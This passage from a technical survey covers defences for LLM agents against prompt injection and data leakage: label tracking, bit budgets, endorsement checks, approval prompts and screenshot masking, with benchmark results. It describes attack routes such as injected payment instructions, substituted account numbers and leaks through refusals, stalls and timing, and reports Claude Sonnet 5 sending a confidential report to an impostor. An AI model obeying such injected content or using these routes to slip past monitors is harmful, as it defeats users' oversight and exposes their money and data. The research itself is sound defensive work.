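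### What an agent gives up for the proof

The team built an agent called Randori in LLMbda, and the theorem restricts how it can debug its programs. Error messages can carry untrusted influence into the next program, as they do in CaMeL's retry loop. Randori therefore tests and fixes its program on invented data, and runs it on the real data only once it works.

Some tasks require an exception to the rules. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the payment has to depend on the file. Randori may therefore endorse chosen values, but it has to write the endorsements into the program before any real data arrive. Once a program endorses a value, the theorem no longer limits how that value affects trusted results, but it still guarantees that endorsement can't release secrets.

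On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each run three times without attacks, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 with its policies off and 18 with them on. Removing endorsement lowered Randori's total from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for each score extends about 20 percentage points in each direction.

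Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The count is low largely because of planning in advance. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a step that the program would never contain, so only the other 47 tested the labels.

### Counting the answers

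A typed answer from a quarantined model is a narrower exception than endorsing free text, and the control it gives the email's sender has a calculable limit. A yes-or-no answer lets the sender choose between two continuations of the task. After *k* such answers, the sender can have chosen among at most 2ᵏ continuations, even if the planner bases each question on earlier answers, because everything else the planner uses is trusted or random. An answer from a list of *n* options counts as log₂ *n* bits.

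FIDES labels each answer with its type but doesn't total the bits across answers. The join of two yes-or-no labels is another yes-or-no label, so a context with a hundred such answers, which can encode about twelve characters of ordinary text, has the same type as a context with one.

For the unpaid invoice, the planner might ask three questions about the hidden email:

| Question | Possible answers | Bits |
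|---|---|---|
| Does the email contain an invoice? | 2 | 1 |
| Which of three approved suppliers sent it? | 3 | 1.58 |
| Is payment due this week? | 2 | 1 |

The answers have 12 possible combinations, or 3.58 bits. If the planner stops once it learns there is no invoice, only 7 different plans remain. These counts leave out the account number and the amount, because they pass through variables the planner never reads. An eight-digit account number alone has 100 million possible values, or 26.6 bits, so the system needs separate checks to stop an attacker from substituting a false one.

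The same calculation gives a limit for the blind computer-use plans by Foerster and colleagues, which average about 24 branches that depend on a quarantined model's report. If a run passed through all 24 in sequence, the screen's contents could determine which of 2²⁴ paths (about 16.8 million) it took. The true number is probably far lower, because many branches are nested inside others and a run reaches only some of them. If paths never rejoined after splitting, 24 branches would produce only 25 endings. However, a branch inside a loop can add as much as one bit each time the loop repeats.

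The plan also uses the quarantined model's answers to set the coordinates of its clicks. A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about 2.1 million pixels, so one pair of coordinates can carry 21 bits. One click can therefore give the screen almost as much control as all 24 branches together do.

### Why a few bits can still do harm

Limiting how many bits of untrusted data reach the planner makes it hard to pass along a written instruction or an attacker's address, but it doesn't limit the damage from a choice the plan already offers. If the planner will delete a folder when a quarantined model answers "yes" and keep it when the answer is "no", an attacker needs to control only one bit to have the folder deleted. Choosing among a thousand harmless colours takes about ten bits and does much less damage.

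In some tasks, the agent's answer is the only outcome. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the examples of reviewing a paper and ranking products, where the agent has to read untrusted material to reach a decision. An attacker can use that material to sway the decision without giving any command. The paper proposes a requirement called *judgment integrity*, under which the decision should depend only on the parts of the material that matter for the task.

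This requirement suits such tasks better than noninterference, which would forbid a paper from influencing its own review. But labels can't enforce this requirement, because relevant evidence and manipulation may be in the same paragraph from the same source. The system can only make sure that either answer leads to an acceptable action.

### Trident's budgets

*Trident* (November 2026) counts the bits the planner learns from untrusted data and stops it from learning more once it reaches a limit. It uses this count here instead of labels because of label creep, a problem already known from ordinary programs. A compiler can lower a label where an `if` statement ends, but an agent that plans again after every observation has no such point, so a label on its decisions could never be lowered.

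Besides a planner and a quarantined model, the system has a third model that writes rules for the task, using only the user's request, the administrator's general rules and the tool descriptions. A *monitor*, which is ordinary code, checks every output and charges the planner for what it learns:

| What the planner learns | Charge in bits |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 |
| One of *k* categories | log₂ *k* |
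| One of *n* candidates, or none of them | log₂(*n* + 1) |
| A count from 0 to *N* | log₂(*N* + 1) |
| That a variable now holds extracted or drafted text | 0 |
| Whether a query or call succeeded, if hidden data could affect this | 1 |

The last charge comes from a feedback budget σ and the others from an influence budget β. The monitor sets each charge independently of the answer, because otherwise the remaining budget could reveal extra information to the planner.

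The attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different *traces* when the user's request and approvals and all random choices are held fixed. A trace is the sequence of the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls carried out, excluding the contents of variables. When the budgets β and σ are both zero, the trace is the same whatever the attacker writes, which is noninterference for the plan. The team also checked this proof by computer.

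In *Trident*'s invoice example, the planner learns whether an email contains an invoice and which of three known suppliers sent it. These answers carry 2.58 bits. The amount stays in a variable. The rules allow one payment of at most $5,000, and only to an account in the company's own supplier records. The email could still make the agent pay the wrong one of the three suppliers. The payment rules set this limit on the damage, and it would be the same if the answers carried 20 bits.

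The team tested the system on ReplanInject, a new set of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on untrusted content. The table shows the results for runs that contained an attack. For the last column, the test setup approved every request that Trident made to the user.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Tasks completed, Trident | Attacks that succeeded, Trident |
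|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 68.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 12.9% | 64.4% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.3% | 62.5% | 55.2% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 26.0% | 74.2% | 3.9% |

CaMeL and FIDES blocked nearly all of these attacks, but with GPT-4.1 and no attack, they completed only 7.4 and 4.4 percent of the tasks, respectively. When a user could approve blocked calls, FIDES with Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2 percent of attacked runs, more than Trident. However, in 90 percent of FIDES's runs, the planner had by then read free text derived from untrusted data, which left the user's approval as the only safeguard.

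No attack succeeded against Trident when a simulated user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's call. A real user would find this harder because approving was usually the right response. Attacked runs produced about one approval request each, and only 5.7 to 8.8 percent of the requests showed the attacker's call.

The budgets did not affect these results, because the team set them too high to run out. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total allow 16.8 million traces. When the team replayed the GPT-4.1 runs with each budget capped at 32 bits, task completion under attack fell from 54.2 to 49.0 percent and attack success from 4.1 to 3.1 percent. The replay figures are estimates, since a planner shown its shrinking budget might have made fewer queries.

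The evidence for hiding the text is stronger. When planning models read tool outputs directly, they received a median of 376 to 400 characters of the injected text. No planner in Trident received a piece longer than 46 characters, and every piece of 24 or more characters also appeared in runs without an attack or in the planner's own proposals. Of the 48 failed runs the team examined, only one failed because the planner needed something it couldn't read. In most of the others, a model made an ordinary mistake, such as choosing the wrong record.

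### Refusals, stalled runs and delays

A security check can itself create an implicit flow when it blocks a call. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that asks for a protected file and is told that it lacks permission. The agent can infer that the file exists and mention this in a later message. An ordinary taint tracker has nothing to label, because the file's contents never reached the agent.

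Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each refusal as an event, links the next tool call to it, and blocks any call with such a link. In three constructed scenarios, including one where data leaked through a refusal, ARM blocked every attack and a simpler monitor blocked none. Each scenario depended on a feature that the simpler monitor lacked, so the test gives little evidence of how ARM would perform in ordinary use.

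The rule looks too strict because, applied literally, it lets one refusal end the session. ARM would block the call after any refusal, even a harmless one, and that second refusal would cause the next call to be blocked too. Chinaei expects false alarms and suggests an adjustable time window. Trident instead reports to the planner only that a call failed, without a reason, and counts one bit if hidden data could have caused the failure.

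A run that never finishes can also leak information, and LLMbda's theorem does not cover this. Leaking one bit per run may be acceptable, but Cecchetti points out in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) that a system that restarts stalled programs lets an attacker repeat the leak. CaMeL's retry loop has this weakness, and Garby and colleagues explain that an attacker could use it to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

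To close the gap completely, existing methods either require every loop condition to be public or forbid public output after a loop whose condition is not. Under the second restriction, an agent would be unable to send a message after any step that hidden data could stall.

Cecchetti proposes allowing such leaks only where an attacker can't influence them. In his example, a map application is allowed to reveal something about the user's location when a poor signal makes it hang, but untrusted code is not allowed to hang on purpose. An agent would often break this rule, because the author of an email can try to make the quarantined model fail while reading it.

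Delays raise the same problem. FIDES's proof doesn't cover timing, and Trident's assumes the planner can't observe it. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that calls tools, but a screenshot often contains a clock, and a page that is still loading looks different from a finished one. A planner that sees only the trusted parts of the screen could still learn how long an untrusted step took. To prevent this, the system would have to hide the clock and take its screenshots on a schedule that untrusted content couldn't affect.

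### Written reasoning as a record of influence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If that text listed everything that influenced an action, a system could drop the labels of any inputs not listed.

But a model can act on what it reads without writing any reasoning. In the booking tests by Zhou and colleagues, the DeepSeek model confirmed fewer harmful bookings when a coworker's email stated the danger in one sentence, even with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The sentence changed the model's actions in many runs, with no written reasoning to inspect for its influence.

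A model's written reasoning can also be wrong about why it acted. When Foerster and colleagues misled a vision model with altered pixels, the model still gave a plausible reason for its click. Such an explanation comes from the same model that read the attacker's content, so under the conservative rule it carries the same untrusted label as the click. Chinaei does not claim full noninterference for ARM because the model's internal reasoning is opaque. The monitor relies instead on tool calls, their results and refusals.

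Reasoning text can still support adding a label or investigating a run. If a model writes that it is paying because an email says so, that is good evidence that the email influenced it, but the label has to stay even if the model doesn't mention the email. Finding out whether the email mattered requires comparing the run with one that lacked it. The auditor by Cai and colleagues only estimates this comparison, using a judge model.

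## When may an untrusted value be used in an action?

Even if the planner never sees the email, the system must endorse the account number as trusted before the agent can pay the unpaid invoice. If the system endorses whatever the email contains, the sender decides where the money goes, but the agent can't pay a bill that arrives by email if the system never endorses anything.

### What, who, where and when

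Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort policies for releasing secrets by whether they restrict what information the program may release, who controls the release, where in the system it may happen, or when. A policy that restricts only one of these can still let an attacker learn the secret. In their example, a shop may release up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase, for its logs. This limits what the shop releases but not who picks the digits, so an attacker who requests different digits each time learns the whole number after a few purchases.

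A policy can also limit what a program may do with a secret. *Polymorphic Relaxed Noninterference* (Cruz and Tanter, 2019) gives a password a type that lets a program publish only the result of comparing the password with a guess. Enough guesses would still reveal the password, so a safe policy must also limit how often the program may answer.

Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that the same four questions apply to endorsement. For the invoice, the answers might be:

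| Question | A possible answer for the account number |
|---|---|
| What may the system endorse? | the account number, but no other text from the email |
| Who controls the decision? | the user, through stored supplier records that the email can't change |
| Where may it happen? | only in the code that prepares the call to `pay` |
| When may it happen? | once, after the user has received the goods |

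### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

The "who" question matters most when the attacker knows how the system works. *Robust declassification*, which Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed in 2001, requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches it. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, express this as a comparison of four runs, with two secrets and two attacks. In the notation used earlier:

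```
if    observed(C, secret 1, attack A) = observed(C, secret 2, attack A)
then  observed(C, secret 1, attack B) = observed(C, secret 2, attack B)
```

If one attack can't tell two secrets apart, no other attack may be able to either. Programming languages enforce this rule by allowing declassification only at points that untrusted data can't influence. Otherwise, an attacker could trigger an unintended release or swap in a different secret just before a legitimate release.

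Endorsement can also go wrong when the endorsed value contains a secret that the attacker can't read. A login program has to endorse a visitor's guess before the guess may affect what the program reveals about the password. Cecchetti and colleagues show that faulty code can pass the stored password to the checker as the "guess". Earlier label systems accept this because the guess has a secret label, and the attacker logs in without knowing the password. In another example, Bob isn't allowed to read Alice's sealed bid in an auction, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" and win by the smallest possible margin once the auctioneer endorses it.

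Both programs endorse a value that its supposed author could not have known. *Transparent endorsement* forbids this by allowing a value to be endorsed only if whoever supplied it is allowed to read the information that went into it. Cecchetti and colleagues use the term *nonmalleable information flow* for transparent endorsement combined with robust declassification.

The same fault could occur with the invoice. Suppose a quarantined model reads a screenshot that shows both the email and the bank balance, and the email describes the amount due as everything in the account. The model might return the balance, which is a well-formed amount. If the system endorsed it and paid, the supplier would get the money and learn the balance. Transparent endorsement would reject the amount, because the supplier had no right to read the balance. Showing the quarantined model only the email would prevent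 the problem earlier.

### Routes that agents use

Four methods for agents lower a restriction in different ways.

| Route | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted answer type | the sender's own sentences reaching the planner | a false value of the right type gets through |
| User approval | any value that the user recognizes as wrong | the user approves without checking |
| One-time release | reuse of an approval for other content or another recipient | the user can approve the wrong release, and the data stay untrusted |
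| Comparison with a trusted source | any value that the source rules out | many values have no such source |

*The LLMbda Calculus* gives an example of a restricted answer. An agent acknowledges incoming emails and uses a category chosen by a quarantined model as the subject line. The program maps the model's answer to one of a few fixed tags and then endorses the tag. A malicious sender can change which tag appears but can't write the subject line. This is safe as long as every tag is acceptable. An account number can't be restricted this way unless the user already keeps a short list of acceptable ones.

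User approval can be used for any untrusted value. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to protect an agent's long-term memory. Before an untrusted value from memory can reach a sensitive tool, a gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and the user must confirm it. A computer-assisted proof shows that if two runs have the same user inputs, random choices, displays and user decisions, the planner behaves identically in both. Hidden text in memory can therefore influence the planner only through what the user is shown and decides.

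However, an approval in this system covers more than one action, because it is tied to an exact value and a particular tool but not to a particular task, purpose, time or combination of arguments. The system could therefore make a third payment that the user never reviewed, using an account number the user confirmed for one invoice and an amount confirmed for another.

### How well people check

People also approve actions they shouldn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40.3 percent) that permission prompts showed them. Participants who had written their own permission rules approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions that still reached them. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the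 rules determined which actions produced a prompt.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script but not what the script does to the user's files. Because the reports cover only incidents, they don't show how often approval works.

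A system could prompt the user less often by learning from past answers. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than trust. A system that turned such approvals into standing permission would stop asking about actions the user had never decided to trust.

Better approval prompts may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses actions that look harmless separately but together do something the user has forbidden. Its review screen first shows what the pending action would do, then uses tracked data flows to show how earlier steps led to that result. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster with this screen than with a log of the same evidence, but the sample was too small to establish how much the approval rates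 differed.

### A release that works once

*Agent libOS* makes each approval much narrower. When an agent wants to send sensitive data to a recipient who isn't automatically cleared to receive it, the runtime can ask a person for a one-time release. The release is tied to the exact content, the recipient, the versions of the source files, their labels, the current task and a deadline. The runtime checks these again just before sending, then uses up the release. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the runtime doesn't restore the release or resend the message.

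The labels on the source data don't change, so the next message needs its own check. Checking each message prevents an attacker from getting approval for a harmless document and then substituting another or sending the approved one elsewhere. It can't stop the recipient from forwarding the document.

Such a release applies only to secrecy. It doesn't make untrusted data trusted, so it could not permit the payment to the account in the email. Changing an object's integrity label requires a separate administrative permission, which the model can't request through its ordinary memory tools. Endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted, could be bound just as narrowly. A user could approve a single call to `pay`, for this account and this amount, to be made before Friday, and the approval would not cover any other payment.

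### Deriving the answer without seeing the candidate

Seip and colleagues avoid asking the user during the task. Their agent, SA-CUA, endorses a hidden value only if it matches an expectation from an independent source:

1. The planner requests a value of a stated type, such as an email address, from the quarantined model. As in FIDES, it receives only a variable name.
2. A component that hasn't seen the value works out what it should be from trusted sources, such as the user's instruction, a contact list, an approved website or what the planning model learned in training. The result can be one value, a list or a pattern.
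3. Ordinary code puts the two in a standard form and tests whether they match. No model judges the result.
4. If they match, SA-CUA relabels the value as trusted and shows it to the planner. Otherwise, the value stays hidden.

The candidate can affect whether the match succeeds, but it can't change the expectation or the test. In one run, a forum thread contained a link to a software plugin with the owner's name slightly altered. The model generated a different name from its own knowledge, so the endorsement failed. SA-CUA then checked the generated name against GitHub and installed the genuine plugin.

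For the invoice, the expected value could come from the user's stored supplier records:

```
account  = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", email, type=account_number)
expected = supplier_records[supplier].account    # found without using `account`

if normalize(account) == normalize(expected):
    endorse(account)
else:
    stop("The account number differs from the stored record.")
```

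A false account number in the email now stops the payment. If the number matches the one in the record, the system could have read the endorsed number from there anyway, so the email has contributed only one bit, the fact that the two agree.

The protection depends on where `supplier` comes from. If the email selects the record, its sender can still choose which known supplier gets paid. SA-CUA similarly requires the address of a list on an approved website to contain a term from the user's task, so that an attacker can't pick the list. Before it starts, SA-CUA also checks whether a task describes its values well enough to endorse them. It would probably send back the user's request, "pay the invoice in the open email", which names no supplier. "Pay this month's invoice from Acme" would be easier to check.

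The amount needs a separate source, such as a purchase order. The supplier records need protection too. If the agent could update a record because an email announced new bank details, the comparison would only confirm the attacker's account number. A real supplier that changes banks would also fail the check, so the user would have to verify the new account number another way, such as by calling a phone number already on file.

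Some of SA-CUA's expectations are broader, and an attacker can still choose any value that meets them. For packages in the official Ubuntu archive, the name may only need to exist there, so an attacker could substitute a different genuine package. If the task doesn't specify a version number, SA-CUA may check only the number's form and whether the official list contains it, which could allow an old version with known flaws.

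A comparison is not enough to check a command, so SA-CUA splits a command from an untrusted page into its parts, checks each value, and rebuilds the command instead of running the page's text. In one test, a comment contained an instruction to stop the printing service before downloading a project. The permissions that the planner had declared for the task covered the download but not stopping a service, so SA-CUA refused to stop it.

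### Why a second opinion is not enough

Seip and colleagues reject the simpler method of showing another model the account number and asking whether it is right, because the candidate value can itself influence the answer. A package name, for example, can be long enough to contain a claim that it is the correct package. Even a bare number can sway a model that tends to agree with what it is shown. Under the conservative rule for labels, the model's answer is as untrusted as the candidate, so it can't justify raising the candidate's label.

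A model can still help if it answers before the candidate value enters its prompt. SA-CUA prompts its model for the name of the package that prints coloured text, without including the attacker's value. The answer may be wrong or out of date, but the attacker's page hasn't influenced it.

There is little evidence for the simpler method, as the tests of PerMIT show. Jiang and colleagues tried three kinds of language-model approver, and no attack succeeded with any of them. But the approvers had little to stop, because even when the gate accepted every request, attacks succeeded in at most 10 percent of cases, and in none with two of the four agent models. The team left tests of attacks written to persuade a particular approver for later work.

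### What SA-CUA completed

Seip and colleagues ran SA-CUA on the same three sets of attacks as the blind planner. The tasks adapted from WASP don't require reading the attack. The false-value tasks swap in a wrong value of the right type. In the tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark for computer-use agents, the attack presents a harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. They also ran SA-CUA on two sets without attacks.

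No attack succeeded against SA-CUA. In each cell below, the first figure is for Qwen3.8-27B as the planner and the second for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted WASP (42 tasks) | 4.8% / 7.1% | 81.7% / 97.6% | 88.9% / 100.0% |
| Adapted RedTeamCUA (65) | 46.2% / 38.5% | 95.4% / 98.5% | 86.2% / 81.5% |
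| False values (78) | 43.6% / 38.5% | 53.4% / 60.3% | 50.9% / 69.2% |
| OSWorld, no attack (36) | – | 58.3% / 58.3% | 30.6% / 38.9% |
| Ten test websites, no attack (99) | – | 90.9% / 91.9% | 50.5% / 49.5% |

The attack rates for Qwen count a task if any of three runs failed, while Luna had one run per task.

SA-CUA did well under attack, but without an attack it lost a third to almost half of the tasks that the undefended agent completed. In the tests with false values, it completed 83 and 100 percent of the forum tasks with the two models, but only 8 and 36 percent of the tasks in Thunderbird, a mail program. The mail tasks are the closest to the unpaid invoice because they included collecting invoices from named suppliers.

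The completion rates on the RedTeamCUA tasks also assume that the user will clarify vague instructions. About a fifth of the tasks had instructions too vague for endorsement, such as to install whatever package a thread discusses. SA-CUA rejected all of these, and the test setup automatically supplied a clearer version, while the undefended agent had to work from the original. When the instruction stated both the procedure and the value, SA-CUA completed 98.7 and 100 percent of tasks.

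To measure the effect of endorsement, the team removed it from the Qwen version, showed typed answers directly to the planner and allowed clicks in hidden regions. Attacks then succeeded in only 1.5 percent of the RedTeamCUA tasks and 3.8 percent of the false-value tasks, so hiding the attacker's sentences had already stopped most attacks. Without endorsement, completion rose from 80.0 to 98.5 percent on the RedTeamCUA tasks but fell from 92.9 to 69.0 percent on the WASP tasks, because the agent no longer had its tool for revealing buttons it needed. The team ran each version only once per task.

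In successful runs with Luna, SA-CUA's planner used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. About 73 percent of its tokens were fixed instructions and tool descriptions that the software resends at each step. With the usual discount for repeated text, the cost was 4.2 times as high. Training a model to use the endorsement tools might shorten these instructions, but the team hasn't tried this.

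### Facts that exist only in untrusted text

Some of the lost tasks can't be done safely by comparing an untrusted value with a trusted one. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to send $100 to a shop using "the correct account number", which appears only on an untrusted part of the page. The undefended agent completes the payment, but SA-CUA can't because it has no trusted value to compare the number with. Seip and colleagues give another example, in which a user wants to buy a laptop that meets some condition and only the seller's description indicates whether it does.

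SA-CUA can still tell the user what the page contains, and the user can supply the missing fact or decide whether to accept the risk. A price limit and a right of return would limit what the user could lose if the laptop's description were false, but they would not establish that the description is true.

Agreement among several untrusted sources is weaker evidence than it seems, since one attacker may control them all. In Seip and colleagues' forum attacks, fake replies supported the false link. Jiang and colleagues propose a more careful version for shared memories, in which an entry becomes trusted after enough different users confirm it, and a panel reviews disputed entries. For one set of assumed reviewer error rates, they calculate that a poisoned entry has at most a 0.896 percent chance of becoming trusted per attempt. The risk is higher if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes,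 as copies of one model might. The method also works only for facts that many people use, which might include a supplier's account number but would not include the amount on one customer's invoice.

### Ten hard tasks for newer models

The losses are easier to justify if these attacks still work on capable models. Seip and colleagues chose ten attacks they considered hard and ran them against two Claude models without SA-CUA, using Anthropic's default settings and safety classifiers. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 completed eight tasks, but in the other two it sent a confidential sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's.

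The Sonnet result shows that a false value can defeat a commercial system with its safeguards on. The Opus result is much weaker evidence that Opus needs no further protection. If each attack had a one-in-four chance of success, all ten would fail about 6 percent of the time. The difference between the models was only two attacks in ten, which could easily be chance, so the test doesn't establish that Opus is safer than Sonnet. The team also didn't adapt its attacks to Opus, as a determined attacker would.

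The test can't show that Opus 5 needs SA-CUA either. The team reports no results for SA-CUA with a Claude model, so we don't know how many tasks Claude models would lose with it. If the loss were similar to that for Qwen and Luna, most users would probably accept SA-CUA only where one mistake could be very expensive. A smaller measure would have prevented both of Sonnet's failures. If the agent sent mail through a tool with a separate recipient field, ordinary code could check that address against the user's contacts before sending, without hiding anything on the screen.

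## Can private data seen on a screen be kept from leaving?

Systems that label parts of a screen mostly protect integrity. SA-CUA, for example, hides strangers' text from the planner but leaves the user's own files visible because they are trustworthy, even though they are often the most private things on the screen. In the invoice example, hiding the email still leaves the user's bank balance in view.

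A screenshot also shows much that the task doesn't need. In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks a phone agent to send a beach photo to Bob. While looking for Bob and the photo, the agent may capture recent contacts, message previews and unrelated pictures.

Most agents then send the screenshot to a model on a company's servers. The company therefore has the screenshot before the readers policy described earlier checks any tool calls. As Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *PriMobiBench*, a provider may keep such data for up to 30 days by default in the logs it uses to detect abuse.

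A model that has read a secret can also paraphrase it or attach a picture of it, and the exact matching in *VisualLeakBench* would miss both.

### Masking the screenshot before the model reads it

To measure what a curious provider could learn, Cen and colleagues put 2,960 invented private details into screenshots from 320 recorded runs of Android apps. GPT-5-mini recognized 82.5 percent of them in one comparison and 74.7 percent in another. By combining clues across a run, it also inferred about 70 percent of the attributes in the users' profiles. People judge this risk poorly. When 16 volunteers looked at such runs and rated an attribute's exposure as low or uncertain, the models correctly inferred it in 32 percent of cases.

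The team then had a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, find private content and blur it before the screenshot left the phone.

| What the mask covers | Private details GPT-5-mini recognized | Profile attributes it inferred | Expected actions chosen by four phone agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 69.5% | 80.7–94.3% |
| Private regions, drawn coarsely | 69.1% | 57.9% | 53.3–68.4% |
| Separate private elements | 53.8% | 45.1% | 64.2–80.1% |
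| Separate private elements that the task doesn't need | 57.1% | 47.2% | 72.6–88.4% |

The paper's abstract reports up to 58 percent less profiling with a performance loss of about 8 percent, but these figures come from different rows. The mask in the last row reduced profiling by 31 to 47 percent, depending on the model, and reduced the agents' correct actions by 6 to 10 percent. GPT-5-mini could still recognize more than half of the private details, so this kind of masking reduces exposure but doesn't guarantee that private data stays hidden.

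The weak point of masking is finding the private content. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 4,080 screenshots with hand-labelled private regions. On average, the models could tell whether a screenshot contained anything private 89.0 percent of the time on Android and 63.3 percent on PCs, but they located only 52.9 percent of the private items on Android and 13.5 percent on PCs. The test required a fairly exact box, so a larger mask might cover more, but the PC figure is still discouraging for desktop agents.

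Masking also makes the agent less accurate at clicking. In the same benchmark, three of the stronger models clicked the right place on Android about 97 percent of the time without masks and 71 to 79 percent of the time with them.

CAPED is designed to hide less. A small language model on the phone identifies which apps, people and items the request involves. Fixed rules then set a default for each kind of screen, such as hiding all pictures in a photo gallery, and further checks reveal the items that match the task. In 28 tasks with planted private data, a weighted measure of leakage in successful runs fell from 0.766 to 0.268. Anonymizing only text lowered it just to 0.752, because pictures and layout reveal so much. With CAPED, the agent no longer completed 13 of the 77 AndroidWorld tasks it had completed without protection. CAPED also treats any screen its rules don't cover as public,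 so it could send an unfamiliar banking app's screen unmasked.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MaskClaw*, add the option of consulting the user. On a trusted device or private server, a model compares the screen with stored rules about the task, the recipient and the user's role, and sets two flags. Ordinary code then chooses:

```
if needs_confirmation:   ask the user
else if needs_masking:   mask the private parts
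else:                    release the screenshot
```

This last step is deterministic, but a model decides what to flag. On 832 reconstructed screens, MaskClaw made the right choice 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for simple pattern matching. It failed to choose masking for 19.6 percent of the screens that needed it, and it consulted the user in only 37.7 percent of the cases that called for it. MaskClaw made its decisions without uploading anything, while the cloud models in the comparison received every raw screenshot before judging whether it was safe to send.

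The safest way to mask the bank balance is to cover the bank's whole window. Ordinary code can do this without a model, using the operating system's record of which program drew the window. This works until the agent has to use the window to make the payment. Something then has to separate the balance from the payment form.

### Tracking values inside the operating system

A banking app holds the balance as a separate value before it draws the screen, so a system that labels the value at that point doesn't have to find it among the pixels. In *AOHP*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) modified Android to do this. Their system stores private values in a vault and gives the agent typed placeholders instead, such as `<payment-card:uuid>`.

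To use a value, the agent sends a request containing the value's placeholder. A trusted component checks the policy, gets the user's approval if necessary, and fills in the field or performs a calculation. If the result is still sensitive, the agent receives another placeholder. Labels follow each value much as in TaintDroid, and the system checks them before it stores or sends anything tainted.

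A model that never receives the balance can't leak it through paraphrase, but this protection depends on recognizing the balance as private. App developers can mark private fields, and detection rules cover apps without such marks. If a field is neither marked nor detected, it reaches the agent in plain text. Zhao and colleagues leave better support for apps that draw their own interfaces to future work.

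The security evidence is limited to five checks on one payment app, which the team built and annotated itself. The system passed all five. For example, the agent saw placeholders instead of account details, and transfers required consent. The checks don't show how many private fields the system would miss in ordinary apps. The agent also completed more of 30 everyday tasks than it did on standard Android, with an average score of 75.6 percent compared with 54.4 percent. But the modified system also gave the agent better interfaces, so the comparison can't show how much the privacy protection reduced performance.

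### Permissions for each item and recipient

GAAP, which Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) present in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, protects secrets even if the model is malicious. It works with agents that call ordinary tools. Users refer to private data by name, as in "given my age, am I eligible to vote?", and GAAP keeps the values in its own database. The model writes a plan in a small language, and an interpreter runs it and tracks the labels. Before each call, the interpreter does roughly this:

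```
for each private item that may have influenced the call:
    for each party that would receive data from the call:
        if there is no saved permission for (item, party):
            ask the user
        if the answer is no:
            block the call
```

The company that runs the model counts as one of the parties, so a private result can go back to the model only with permission. The result's label then spreads to every call in the model's next plan.

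GAAP's labels also cover implicit flows, so a message such as "We will pay today" carries the balance's label if the plan selected it based on the balance. A blocked call returns a labelled error, so the refusal can't leak the secret either. GAAP also logs what each outside service has received, so if an airline returns a passport number that the agent sent it earlier, GAAP restores the number's original label.

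GAAP's guarantee is deterministic, but it assumes that users keep private data out of their prompts and that someone has correctly described where each tool sends data. GAAP doesn't protect integrity, so an injected instruction can still change what the agent does as long as no forbidden data leaves.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks against GAAP on each of 20 tasks, and none succeeded. Two other defences rely on a model's judgment, one to approve each call and the other to write the policy. Each let five of the seven attacks succeed on some tasks. An agent with GAAP completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent on AgentDojo and 10 percent fewer on AgentDyn, whose tasks are less predictable. The researchers assumed in those runs that the user approved every disclosure. Over the two benchmarks, the agent with GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run as the undefended agent and took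 6.7 times as long.

Saved permissions reduced questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. They specify what may be released and to whom, but not when or how often, so one careless approval can allow many later messages. The user can instead allow a disclosure once.

The team didn't test GAAP on screenshots, which it would handle badly. GAAP labels a tool's output by the call that produced it, so a whole screenshot would probably count as one private item. After the user had let the model see the screenshot, even a reply of "Thank you" to a supplier would raise the question of whether the supplier may receive the screenshot's contents. Approving that reply could also permit a later message stating the user's bank balance. A separate bank function that returned only the balance would avoid this problem.

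### Letting a model judge the release

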